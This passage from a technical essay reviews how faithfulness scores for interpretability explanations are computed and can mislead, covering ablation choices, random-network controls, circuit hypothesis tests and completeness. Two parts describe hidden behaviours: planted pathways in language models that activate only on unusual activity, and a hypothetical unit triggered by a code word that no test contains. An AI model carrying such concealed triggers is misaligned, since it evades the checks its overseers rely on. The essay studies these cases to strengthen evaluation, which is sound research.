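| Resample | Activity from another input | Inserts information about the wrong input | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Activity from a matched input without the key information | Someone has to design the matched inputs | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | The tester has to fit it for each task | 100% |

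About 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical part was therefore avoidable, and counting all of it as lost information would overstate the part's importance ninefold. The effect is also large for whole circuits. Circuits of 1,000 edges found and tested with optimal ablation differed from the full model 62% less than those found and tested with mean ablation, and 88% less than those found and tested with resample ablation.

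Optimal ablation does not delete a component perfectly. Li and Janson accept that every available constant may still convey something to later parts of the model. The constant can also carry information common to the whole task, such as the fact that a name comes next.

The replacement value also affects the two scores in opposite directions. Less damage generally means higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness, although Li and Janson measured damage to all the output probabilities, not just the logit difference. Someone who used optimal constants for sufficiency and zeros for comprehensiveness could improve both scores without improving the explanation. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless both scores use the same replacement value.

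### Later evidence on the replacement value

Several later studies found that the choice between zeros and averages made little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits for six tasks from five models, once with zeros and once with averages. For circuits made of heads and blocks, the two sets of accuracy losses had a correlation of 0.97. After they subtracted the loss caused by removing comparable random parts, the average loss for one of their two circuit-finding methods was 56% of the original accuracy with zeros and 59% with averages.

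*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) is an even clearer case. It studies models that continue the pattern when given sums whose answers are one too high. Ablating a few heads restored ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zeros, averages or activity matched to each prompt.

Other papers found large differences. On the Mary and John task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by ablating them one at a time. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with noise and 0.753 with averages. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models to do a task through fewer connections, replacing the rest with activity from corrupted prompts. With averages instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third.

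The number of parts removed probably accounts for much of this. Senthil Kumar's results are consistent with sensitivity growing as the tester ablates more connections, and a test of sufficiency ablates nearly all of them. Li and Subramani removed only the circuit, as a test of comprehensiveness does. Their correlation also shows only that the two methods rank cases similarly, while a grade with fixed cut-offs depends on the scores themselves. If every score falls by ten points, the ranking stays the same but some of the grades change.

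The size of the ablated units affected the study's results more than the replacement value did. When the units were heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. So the same ablation can suggest that a circuit is general or specific to one task, depending on the size of the units.

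### Activity that the model never meets in use

All these methods can put a network into states that never occur when it processes real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen even when every inserted number is normal on its own. Suppose a network's normal states, described by two numbers, fill a circle of radius *r* centred on (0, 0). The states (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on the edge of the circle. Combining the first number of (*r*, 0) with the second number of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from the centre.

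Some of these states are harmless because the difference does not affect what later layers compute. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate pathways that the model never uses on real inputs. The intervention may then produce exactly the answer that the explanation predicts, but through those pathways.

Discarding the interventions that stray furthest from normal activity does not reliably remove misleading results. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and responded only to unusual activity. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", two measures of distance from normal activity, both taken from earlier research, identified these false successes with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46,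 where 0.5 is chance. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They restricted each neuron in those layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

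In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. That is reassuring for the Mary and John work, but Liu and Chen swapped or shifted activity rather than ablating heads, and their check can miss abnormal combinations of activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and larger model, they searched for directions that control whether a verb is singular or plural, excluding the directions the model was known to use. About 30% of the successful interventions from this search relied on out-of-range activity.

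Unusual activity biases the two scores differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that unusual activity should harm performance much more often than it helps. If so, a high sufficiency score is hard to get by accident. But harming performance raises comprehensiveness, so the same activity can make a cited part look more necessary than it is.

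Even sufficiency has exceptions. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected heads of a Llama model and set the rest to zero. The model retained accuracy very well with only one comparison set kept, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that the model has redundant heads.

### Softer perturbations

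Deleting words from a text causes the same problem, since the few words left from a review rarely resemble a real review. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in which each word is kept with a probability equal to its importance score. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the random trials, so the tester needs no cut-off between important and unimportant words. The reverse test removes each word with that same probability.

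*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this test. An explanation method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, which leaves the text closer to the original. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while three established methods kept between 18 and 21 words and were below 0.09. Random scores ranked second of the eight methods tested.

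Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency on the film reviews in both models they tested. But the explanation methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

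The inputs are still artificial. Their formula either keeps each word's vector intact or sets it to zero, so only the choice of words is soft. They acknowledge that the resulting inputs may still differ from anything in natural text. Soft tests remove an arbitrary cut-off and, with the correction, an unfair advantage, but the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

### What to publish with the score

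Comparing the three F1 scores from the introduction (0.36, 0.49 and 0.89) requires knowing the settings behind each. Mahale's short paper is more open than many but still omits several important settings.

| Setting | Reason to publish it | Mahale's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompts and corrupted prompts | Name order alone changes the score | GPT-2 Small; two templates, 25 name pairs, names swapped |
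| Units, and whether the test changes nodes or edges | Edges scored much higher than whole heads | Whole heads |
| Replacement value and the data behind it | Zeros did nine times the damage of the best constant | Not stated |
| Token positions | Ablating at every position lowers the score | Not stated |
| Direction and set | Restoring a signal can be easier than preserving it | Restored single heads to choose them; ablated all six for comprehensiveness |
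| Whether sufficiency comes from a run or a sum | The same six heads can score 61.4% or 100% | A sum, with "contribution" undefined |
| Floor, caps and order of averaging | 85% can become 288% | No floor subtracted; caps and order not stated |
| Spread across prompts | A good average can hide many failures | Given for the cited heads, not for the random ones |
| Score of random parts | It may equal the explanation's score | Given but not discussed |

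Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in the data or settings can yield very different circuits, so they would add a measure of stability. At a minimum, the tester should repeat the ablation with a second replacement value and publish both scores. If the two scores would lead to different grades, the explanation should not receive the higher one.

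## Comparing the score with chance and with rival explanations

Mahale's six heads scored only 0.4 points higher than six random ones, a comparison that can't be made from the F1 score alone. Four comparisons help a grader interpret a score. They are best run in this order because the early ones take little effort and an explanation that fails them needs no further testing.

1. Random parts of the same size: would any six heads, or any ten words, have scored as well?
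2. A randomly initialised network, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing: would the method have found an equally good explanation there?
3. Repeated runs on new data and with other settings: does the same explanation come back?
4. Rival explanations: does an incompatible account of the same behaviour score as well?

### Random words

For explanations that highlight words, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measure how much of the model's score survives when it sees only those words:

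retention = (score on highlighted words − score on empty input) ÷ (score on whole text − score on empty input)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". It gives 0.72 to the explanation, "gorgeous seductive", and 0.50 to an empty input. The explanation therefore raises the score by 0.22 over the empty input and the full text raises it by 0.28, so retention is 0.22 ÷ 0.28, or 0.79. The tester then draws 50 random sets with the same number of words as the explanation and calculates retention for each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. If it beats 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%.

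Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks. They ranked words separately by the model's attention to them and by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. For each of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method, they deleted the words that the explanation did not highlight. In 18 of them, the win rate was below 50%, so the explanation did worse than random words. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

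"Worse than random" is too strong for some of these cases. Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is close to a tie. The lowest was 29.5%, for GPT-2's gradients on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Raw scores can hide the problem completely. In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty graded the reasoning steps that large models write before they answer, using both ERASER's raw scores and win rates. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not. One model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of commonsense questions, but a win rate of 19%. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, so the high raw score was not evidence that the explanation had picked the right steps.

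Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation "faithful" if its win rate is above 60%, but such an explanation can still lose to nearly two in five random sets. The win rate also depends on how the tester handles the other words. For one Llama model, it was 86.4% when the tester deleted them and 42.6% when the tester replaced them with words from other texts. This change moved five of the 28 attention settings across the 55% threshold for positive evidence.

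They also checked whether explanations that people agree with are more faithful. For three models on one dataset, they compared each explanation's win rate with its overlap with the words that people had marked as important. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak link is still possible. But a grader can't substitute agreement with human judgement for a faithfulness test.

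### Five tests for a circuit

Circuits need a different kind of random comparison, because randomly chosen connections may not link the input to the output. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) build random circuits from complete paths through the network, adding paths until the circuit has the required number of connections. They use these circuits in two of their five tests.

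Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester keeps unless the data count strongly against it. In the first three tests the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so rejecting it is bad news for the explanation:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the better score. The tester counts how often the circuit wins. Shi and colleagues tolerated anything from 40% to 60%.
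- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that when the tester removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining network have no relation to those of the full model. The tester measures the association between the two sets of scores, then shuffles one set many times to see how much association arises by chance.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that a given edge matters more than an irrelevant one. To find out what an irrelevant edge does, the tester adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change in score. The edge under test should cause a bigger change than at least 90% of these. If a single edge clearly falls short, after a correction for the number of edges tested, the circuit fails.

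The other two tests are more flexible, and here the null hypothesis describes an unimpressive circuit. Rejecting it is good news:

- **Sufficiency.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit imitates the model better than a random circuit does less than 90% of the time.
- **Partial necessity.** The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time.

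The tester can make the flexible tests harder to pass by using larger random circuits, which are more likely to contain the parts that produce the behavior.

### How six published circuits did

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two synthetic circuits and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The synthetic ones are the Tracr circuit that calculates the proportion of "x" and another that reverses a sequence. Two of the discovered circuits are in GPT-2 Small. One is Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The remaining two are in toy models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

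The percentages show how often the circuit outscored the full model. The last column compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size from anywhere in the model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass | not reported |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass | pass | pass |
| Mary and John | fail (24%) | fail | fail | pass |
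| Later year | fail (7%) | fail | fail | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail | unclear | fail |

The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text counts it as a pass, but an appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as passing and adds that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from irrelevant ones. (The caption of the paper's results table also has its ticks the wrong way round. A tick there means that the circuit passed.)

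All four discovered circuits did well on sufficiency. The two in GPT-2 Small, though small, imitated the model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This is possible because a random circuit can contain most of the network and still lack a few edges that the task depends on. The toy-model circuits beat random circuits that contained 30% of the edges.

Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit and about 50% from the later-year circuit without making either a worse imitation of the model. So both circuits contain edges that the explanation doesn't need, at least for these inputs and this ablation. The Mary and John circuit's performance didn't decline steadily as they removed more edges, which Shi and colleagues connect to heads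 that work against the right answer.

Oddly, in the test of partial necessity, ablating the *entire* model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for both GPT-2 Small circuits. This happened when the ablated activity was replaced with activity from sentences with different names or dates, but not when it was set to zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, but F1 takes half of its information from that kind of damage.

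### What a pass leaves open

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the tester found no clear departure from the ideal. With little data, a bad circuit can pass because the test is too weak to detect its faults. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens, and their induction data came from 40 passages of text.

The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every sentence fails, while one that is far too confident on half the sentences and far too hesitant on the other half passes. Similarly, if the tester removes everything relevant to the task, the scores of what remains will be independent of the full model's, but independence doesn't prove that the tester has done so. The scores would also be independent if what remains got the same good score on every input.

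Beating random circuits is a weak test. It shows that the circuit's score is not due to chance, but a mostly correct circuit with several useless heads would also pass, as the Mary and John circuit did. All five tests also evaluate only a list of edges, so their results would not change if an analyst mislabelled the heads that detect the repeated name.

### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared, by chance, to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

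The paper demonstrates this with BERT, a language model from 2018. It sets all of BERT's weights to random values, so the network contains no learned information about language, and feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews. It then analyzes the activations for the sentiment of the reviews in two ways. The first is to test the main directions of variation in each layer separately, and several correlate with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. The second is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, which predicts sentiment better than chance.

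The correlations are easy to dismiss because, according to the paper, they would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests, which it deliberately leaves out. The probe is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is real. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a classifier can still detect which words were in the review. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment.

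The remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks and count how many match the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the 5% level. *Dead Salmons* used 100 for each of three probing tasks:

- Sentiment in BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
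- Parts of speech in BERT. Only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers do contain this information, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent the input words.
- The location of places in Pythia-160m. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

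The last result shows that the control can also support an explanation, and that "random network" needs a definition. Randomising everything tests whether training matters at all, while randomising only the layers after the word vectors tests whether those layers add anything to the vectors.

Adebayo and colleagues had already applied this idea in 2018 to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output. *Dead Salmons* recounts that the maps can still look plausible after the tester has randomised the model's weights.

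### Labels for features

Tools that explain a model through labelled features also need this control. Many find their features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then writes a label for each feature, and another test checks whether the label predicts where the feature is active.

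Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, and especially for the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. As a further control, they replaced each word given to a trained model with a random vector, drawn anew every time the word occurred. The scores then fell nearly to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

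One explanation is that a feature such as "fires on the word *river*" exists in a random network too, because the same word always enters it as the same vector. The label can therefore be accurate even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random ones most features still responded to only one word or a few. They stress that their result shows only that a high average label score is not enough to establish that features from trained models are meaningful, not that those features are meaningless.

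The autoencoder itself can be the random part. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of their components at random values, or kept them close to random values. These handicapped versions nearly matched the fully trained ones:

| Measure | With random components | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
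| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label scores | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding features for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for grading because it comes from interventions on the model, not from labels. In one version, the "random" directions were not entirely random, because each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves some room to learn.

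Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. A replacement model can therefore imitate the original reasonably well while using features the original doesn't have.

A random network is less useful as a control for ablation scores. An untrained GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" about the same logit as the other name, so the logit difference is close to zero, and formulas that divide by it give meaningless results. Random parts of the trained network are a better comparison for a circuit.

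### Four ways to go wrong

*Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of failure that people often lump together as "fragility", and each calls for a different check.

- Estimation error: the result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analyst ran many tests without a correction. More data and repeated runs help.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. If a behaviour depends on thousands of neurons, no list of six heads will explain it. The analyst should publish the remaining error.
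- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind will not help.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the analyst measures one thing and reports another, as in concluding from a probe that BERT computes sentiment.

The BERT demonstration involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Testing a random network is a good way to detect the mismatch, and repeated runs reveal the estimation error. Neither check can rule out non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

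### Running the analysis again

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change from one run to the next. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated each edge's exact effect on each sentence, and the standard deviation across sentences was often about half the average. Most circuit-finding tools use a faster approximation, for which the standard deviation was often larger than the average. When a tool keeps only the top edges, small changes in these averages produce different circuits.

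The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either. Two circuits of 25 edges that share 18 have an index of 18/32, or 0.56. The average across three models and three tasks was about the same when the researchers redrew the dataset 100 times from its own sentences, with repeats allowed. It was 0.79 for datasets of newly generated sentences and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The figure for redrawn datasets may be lower partly because the circuits were poor, since they disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs.

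Changing the settings had a bigger effect. On the later-year task in a Llama model, one configuration found a circuit of 10 edges and another found one of 28. The two circuits shared three edges, giving an index of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 20% and 19%, and that score was therefore no basis for preferring either.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. The typical circuit in their study would fail this test. However, the test treats all edges alike, so a circuit whose core never changes could fail because of a few borderline edges.

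The tools cause some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how the fast approximation weights each step of its calculation. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, without becoming less faithful.

The effect of wording is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. This is compatible with the 0.80 for paraphrased prompts because that figure compares circuits averaged over whole datasets, and an average over several templates can be stable even if no single sentence uses the average circuit. A grader should therefore repeat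 the analysis for each template. Even then, repeated runs cover only the wordings tested, and a guarantee for all wordings would need a proof.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores on single sentences to division by a small response from the full model, rather than to faults in the circuit.

### Two small circuits with more than one explanation

An explanation can pass all these checks and still have rivals. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is on or off. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if either unit is on. The output therefore always equals X, and A alone, B alone, or both together could explain it.

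Suppose the tester keeps the units an explanation cites and sets the rest to zero. Keeping A, B or both reproduces the output perfectly, so the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B" all get full marks for sufficiency. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "A and B", but we can't use simplicity to choose between "A" and "B" because A and B play identical roles.

A different intervention can. The tester turns X off, forces one unit on and compares the output with what each explanation predicts:

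| Explanation | Sufficient alone? | Predicts the effect of forcing A on? | Predicts the effect of forcing B on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | yes | yes | no |
| "B" | yes | no | yes |
| "A and B" | yes | yes | yes |

Only "A and B" survives. Comprehensiveness would have worked here too, as it did for the loan model's "or" rule. If at least one candidate predicts every result exactly, extra interventions can only shrink the set of surviving explanations. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

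Two explanations can also agree on which parts of a network are involved but disagree on what those parts do. For example, suppose a network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), so its output is on when exactly one of two inputs, P and Q, is on. One explanation is that the network checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then turns the output on if the first is true and the second is false. Another is that it checks for "only P" and "only Q" and turns the output on if either is true.

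| P | Q | At least one | Both | Only P | Only Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | no | no | no | off |
| off | on | yes | no | no | yes | on |
| on | off | yes | no | yes | no | on |
| on | on | yes | yes | no | no | off |

The two algorithms give the same output in every row, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them. Looking inside the model is of limited help, because a unit's activity is a number and someone has to choose the cut-off between "no" and "yes". Suppose a unit has activity 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. It detects "at least one" if the cut-off is 0.3 and "both" if the cut-off is 0.7.

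### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a real network of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that got every answer right with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then listed every way to read its units as logic gates that fit the recorded activity. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

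They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it might be running. They counted a match only if it scored 100% on interchange intervention accuracy, the measure from causal abstraction. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. So even a strict causal test did not single out one algorithm or one location.

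The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts may not apply directly to GPT-2, because the networks studied are tiny and do one simple job. Training a network to do several jobs at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four jobs. The definition of "incompatible" is also broad enough to cover two explanations that place the same algorithm in different units, which many users would treat as one explanation. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small already give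 it several routes to the same answer.

### The impossibility result for attribution methods

Attribution methods score each input by its importance. *Dead Salmons* cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no such method satisfies a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. A vendor therefore can't justify a high grade by saying that its attribution method is reliable in general.

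However, a method that fails somewhere in a broad class of models can still work on a narrower class, or on the particular model the grader has to judge. The proof also concerns scores for inputs, so it is not an argument against circuits, though they have the identifiability problems described above. A grader who wants to know whether deleting the postcode would change a loan decision does not need an attribution method, because they can delete it and run the model again.

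### When a useful explanation is enough

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in terms of different quantities and make the same predictions. Engineers use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the possibility that rival explanations don't matter if an explanation predicts what the model will do or lets someone control it.

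The reply is convincing when all the surviving explanations lead to the same answer to the question the reader will act on. In the loan example, "unit 12 reads the postcode" and "unit 12 reads the applicant's age" fit the test file equally well. A lender who wants to forecast refusals among similar applicants can use either, and a good grade for that purpose would be fair. But a regulator checking for age discrimination, or a rejected applicant deciding whether to move house, needs to know which explanation is right. However high the score, they can't know that until someone tests the model on applicants among whom postcode doesn't predict age.

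*Dead Salmons* points out that a practical benchmark without a control can mislead just as a faithfulness score can. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, for example, autoencoders with random components edited facts as well as trained autoencoders did. An engineer who only wants to edit a fact can use either kind, but a successful edit is no evidence that the model learned the feature used to make it.

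When several explanations remain after testing, the grader should report them all. For the network with two copying units, a tester who has checked only sufficiency can say that A is enough and so is B. That statement deserves full marks, but "the network uses A" does not, even though both come from the same test and have the same score.

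## Looking for what the explanation leaves out

A sufficiency test can't detect an omission, because the tester switches off everything the explanation doesn't cite. In the network with two copying units, an omitted unit is off throughout the test and has no chance to affect the result. The three possible explanations get these scores:

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
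| "A" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "B" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "A and B" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comprehensiveness reveals the omission here only because the omitted unit is active and pushes the output in the same direction as the cited one. Suppose the network also has a unit C that raises the output by 20% and a unit D that lowers it by 20%. The explanation "A and B" still scores 100% on both measures, because C and D cancel out whether A and B are on or off. Or suppose a unit E turns the output on whenever the input contains a code word, and no test input contains it. Every score stays at 100%, and nobody detects E until an input includes the code word.

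For pathways that are active, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes combining two kinds of intervention: corrupting a signal in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted one. The results depend on how the pathways combine:

| How A and B combine | Corrupting A alone | Restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | no loss | full recovery |
| AND (both are needed) | full loss | no recovery |
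| ADDER (each contributes a share) | partial loss | partial recovery |

A tester who only corrupts signals will miss both pathways of an OR, and one who only restores signals will miss both pathways of an AND.

### The Mary and John circuit, class by class

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They took a head's activity from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along the direct route from that head to a chosen later part. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route carried information about who is who. They began with routes that lead straight to the logits, which revealed the name movers, and then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and so on. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

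| Class | Heads | What they do in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 9 in these three classes | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the same position by another route |
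| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are gone |

The backward search alone would have missed the backup heads. Wang and colleagues noticed that every class had several heads with similar functions, so they ablated all three name movers at once. When the logit difference barely fell, they repeated the path patching on the ablated model and kept the eight heads that now had the most direct influence.

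Before the ablation, only four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, one preferred the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence. An analyst who searched the intact model for idle copies of the name movers would therefore have missed the other four.

### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is a systematic version of that accidental discovery:

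incompleteness = | F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |

F is the average logit difference, and K is any set of parts from the circuit. The circuit is complete if the gap between the circuit and the model is small after removing K from both, for *every* K. If the model still works after a removal that disables the circuit, it must be using something the circuit omits. In the copying network, if the explanation is "A", removing A leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with B, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If the explanation is "A and B", the gap is zero for every K.

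The 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, every class of heads, and ten sets built greedily, one part at a time, to make the gap as large as possible. Only the greedy sets produced large gaps, up to 3.09 (the 87% given earlier). These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

The greedy search was so demanding that it failed to separate a better explanation from a worse one. The smaller circuit without backup heads had failed the two easier tests, but its greedy gaps were about as large as those of the 26-head circuit, so a grader who ran only the hardest test would have rated the two equally.

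The criterion also covers only the parts that the tester chooses to remove. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains a block called an MLP as well as attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in both the circuit and the model. In a separate experiment, they ablated the MLPs one at a time, and only the loss of the first did much harm. But when they ablated all the others together, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on parts that the explanation leaves out, and the completeness test could not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Anyone who publishes a completeness result should list the parts that stayed on in every run.

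### When other parts take over

Backup behaviour occurs in other tasks too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text instead of one narrow task. They also found self-repair, but it was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, and later parts of the model sometimes overcorrected.

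This distorts any ablation score, because the measured drop is the head's direct contribution minus the compensation. If a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference and later parts make up 1.5, the measured drop is only 0.5. If they make up 2.3, the head appears harmful. Since the amount of compensation varies between prompts, a tester can't apply a fixed correction.

Some of the repair involves no spare pathway. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to normalisation, in which the model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size before computing the logits. If removing a head makes the activations smaller overall, the model divides by a smaller number, so the remaining components have more effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda trace another part to small groups of neurons that compensate for the missing head. Low comprehensiveness, such as the 22% for Mahale's six heads,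 is therefore a reason to look for an omitted pathway, but the cause may be only a change of scale.

*The Hydra Effect* describes parts of a network that compensate when a layer is ablated, so the parts to hold responsible for an output depend on what is being explained. An explanation of what produced the output should cite the layer that acted in the intact network, but explaining what it would take to stop the behaviour requires citing the compensating parts as well. *The Hydra Effect* warns that ranking parts by the total effect of ablating them does not fully reflect how the intact network works.

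### Attribution graphs and error nodes

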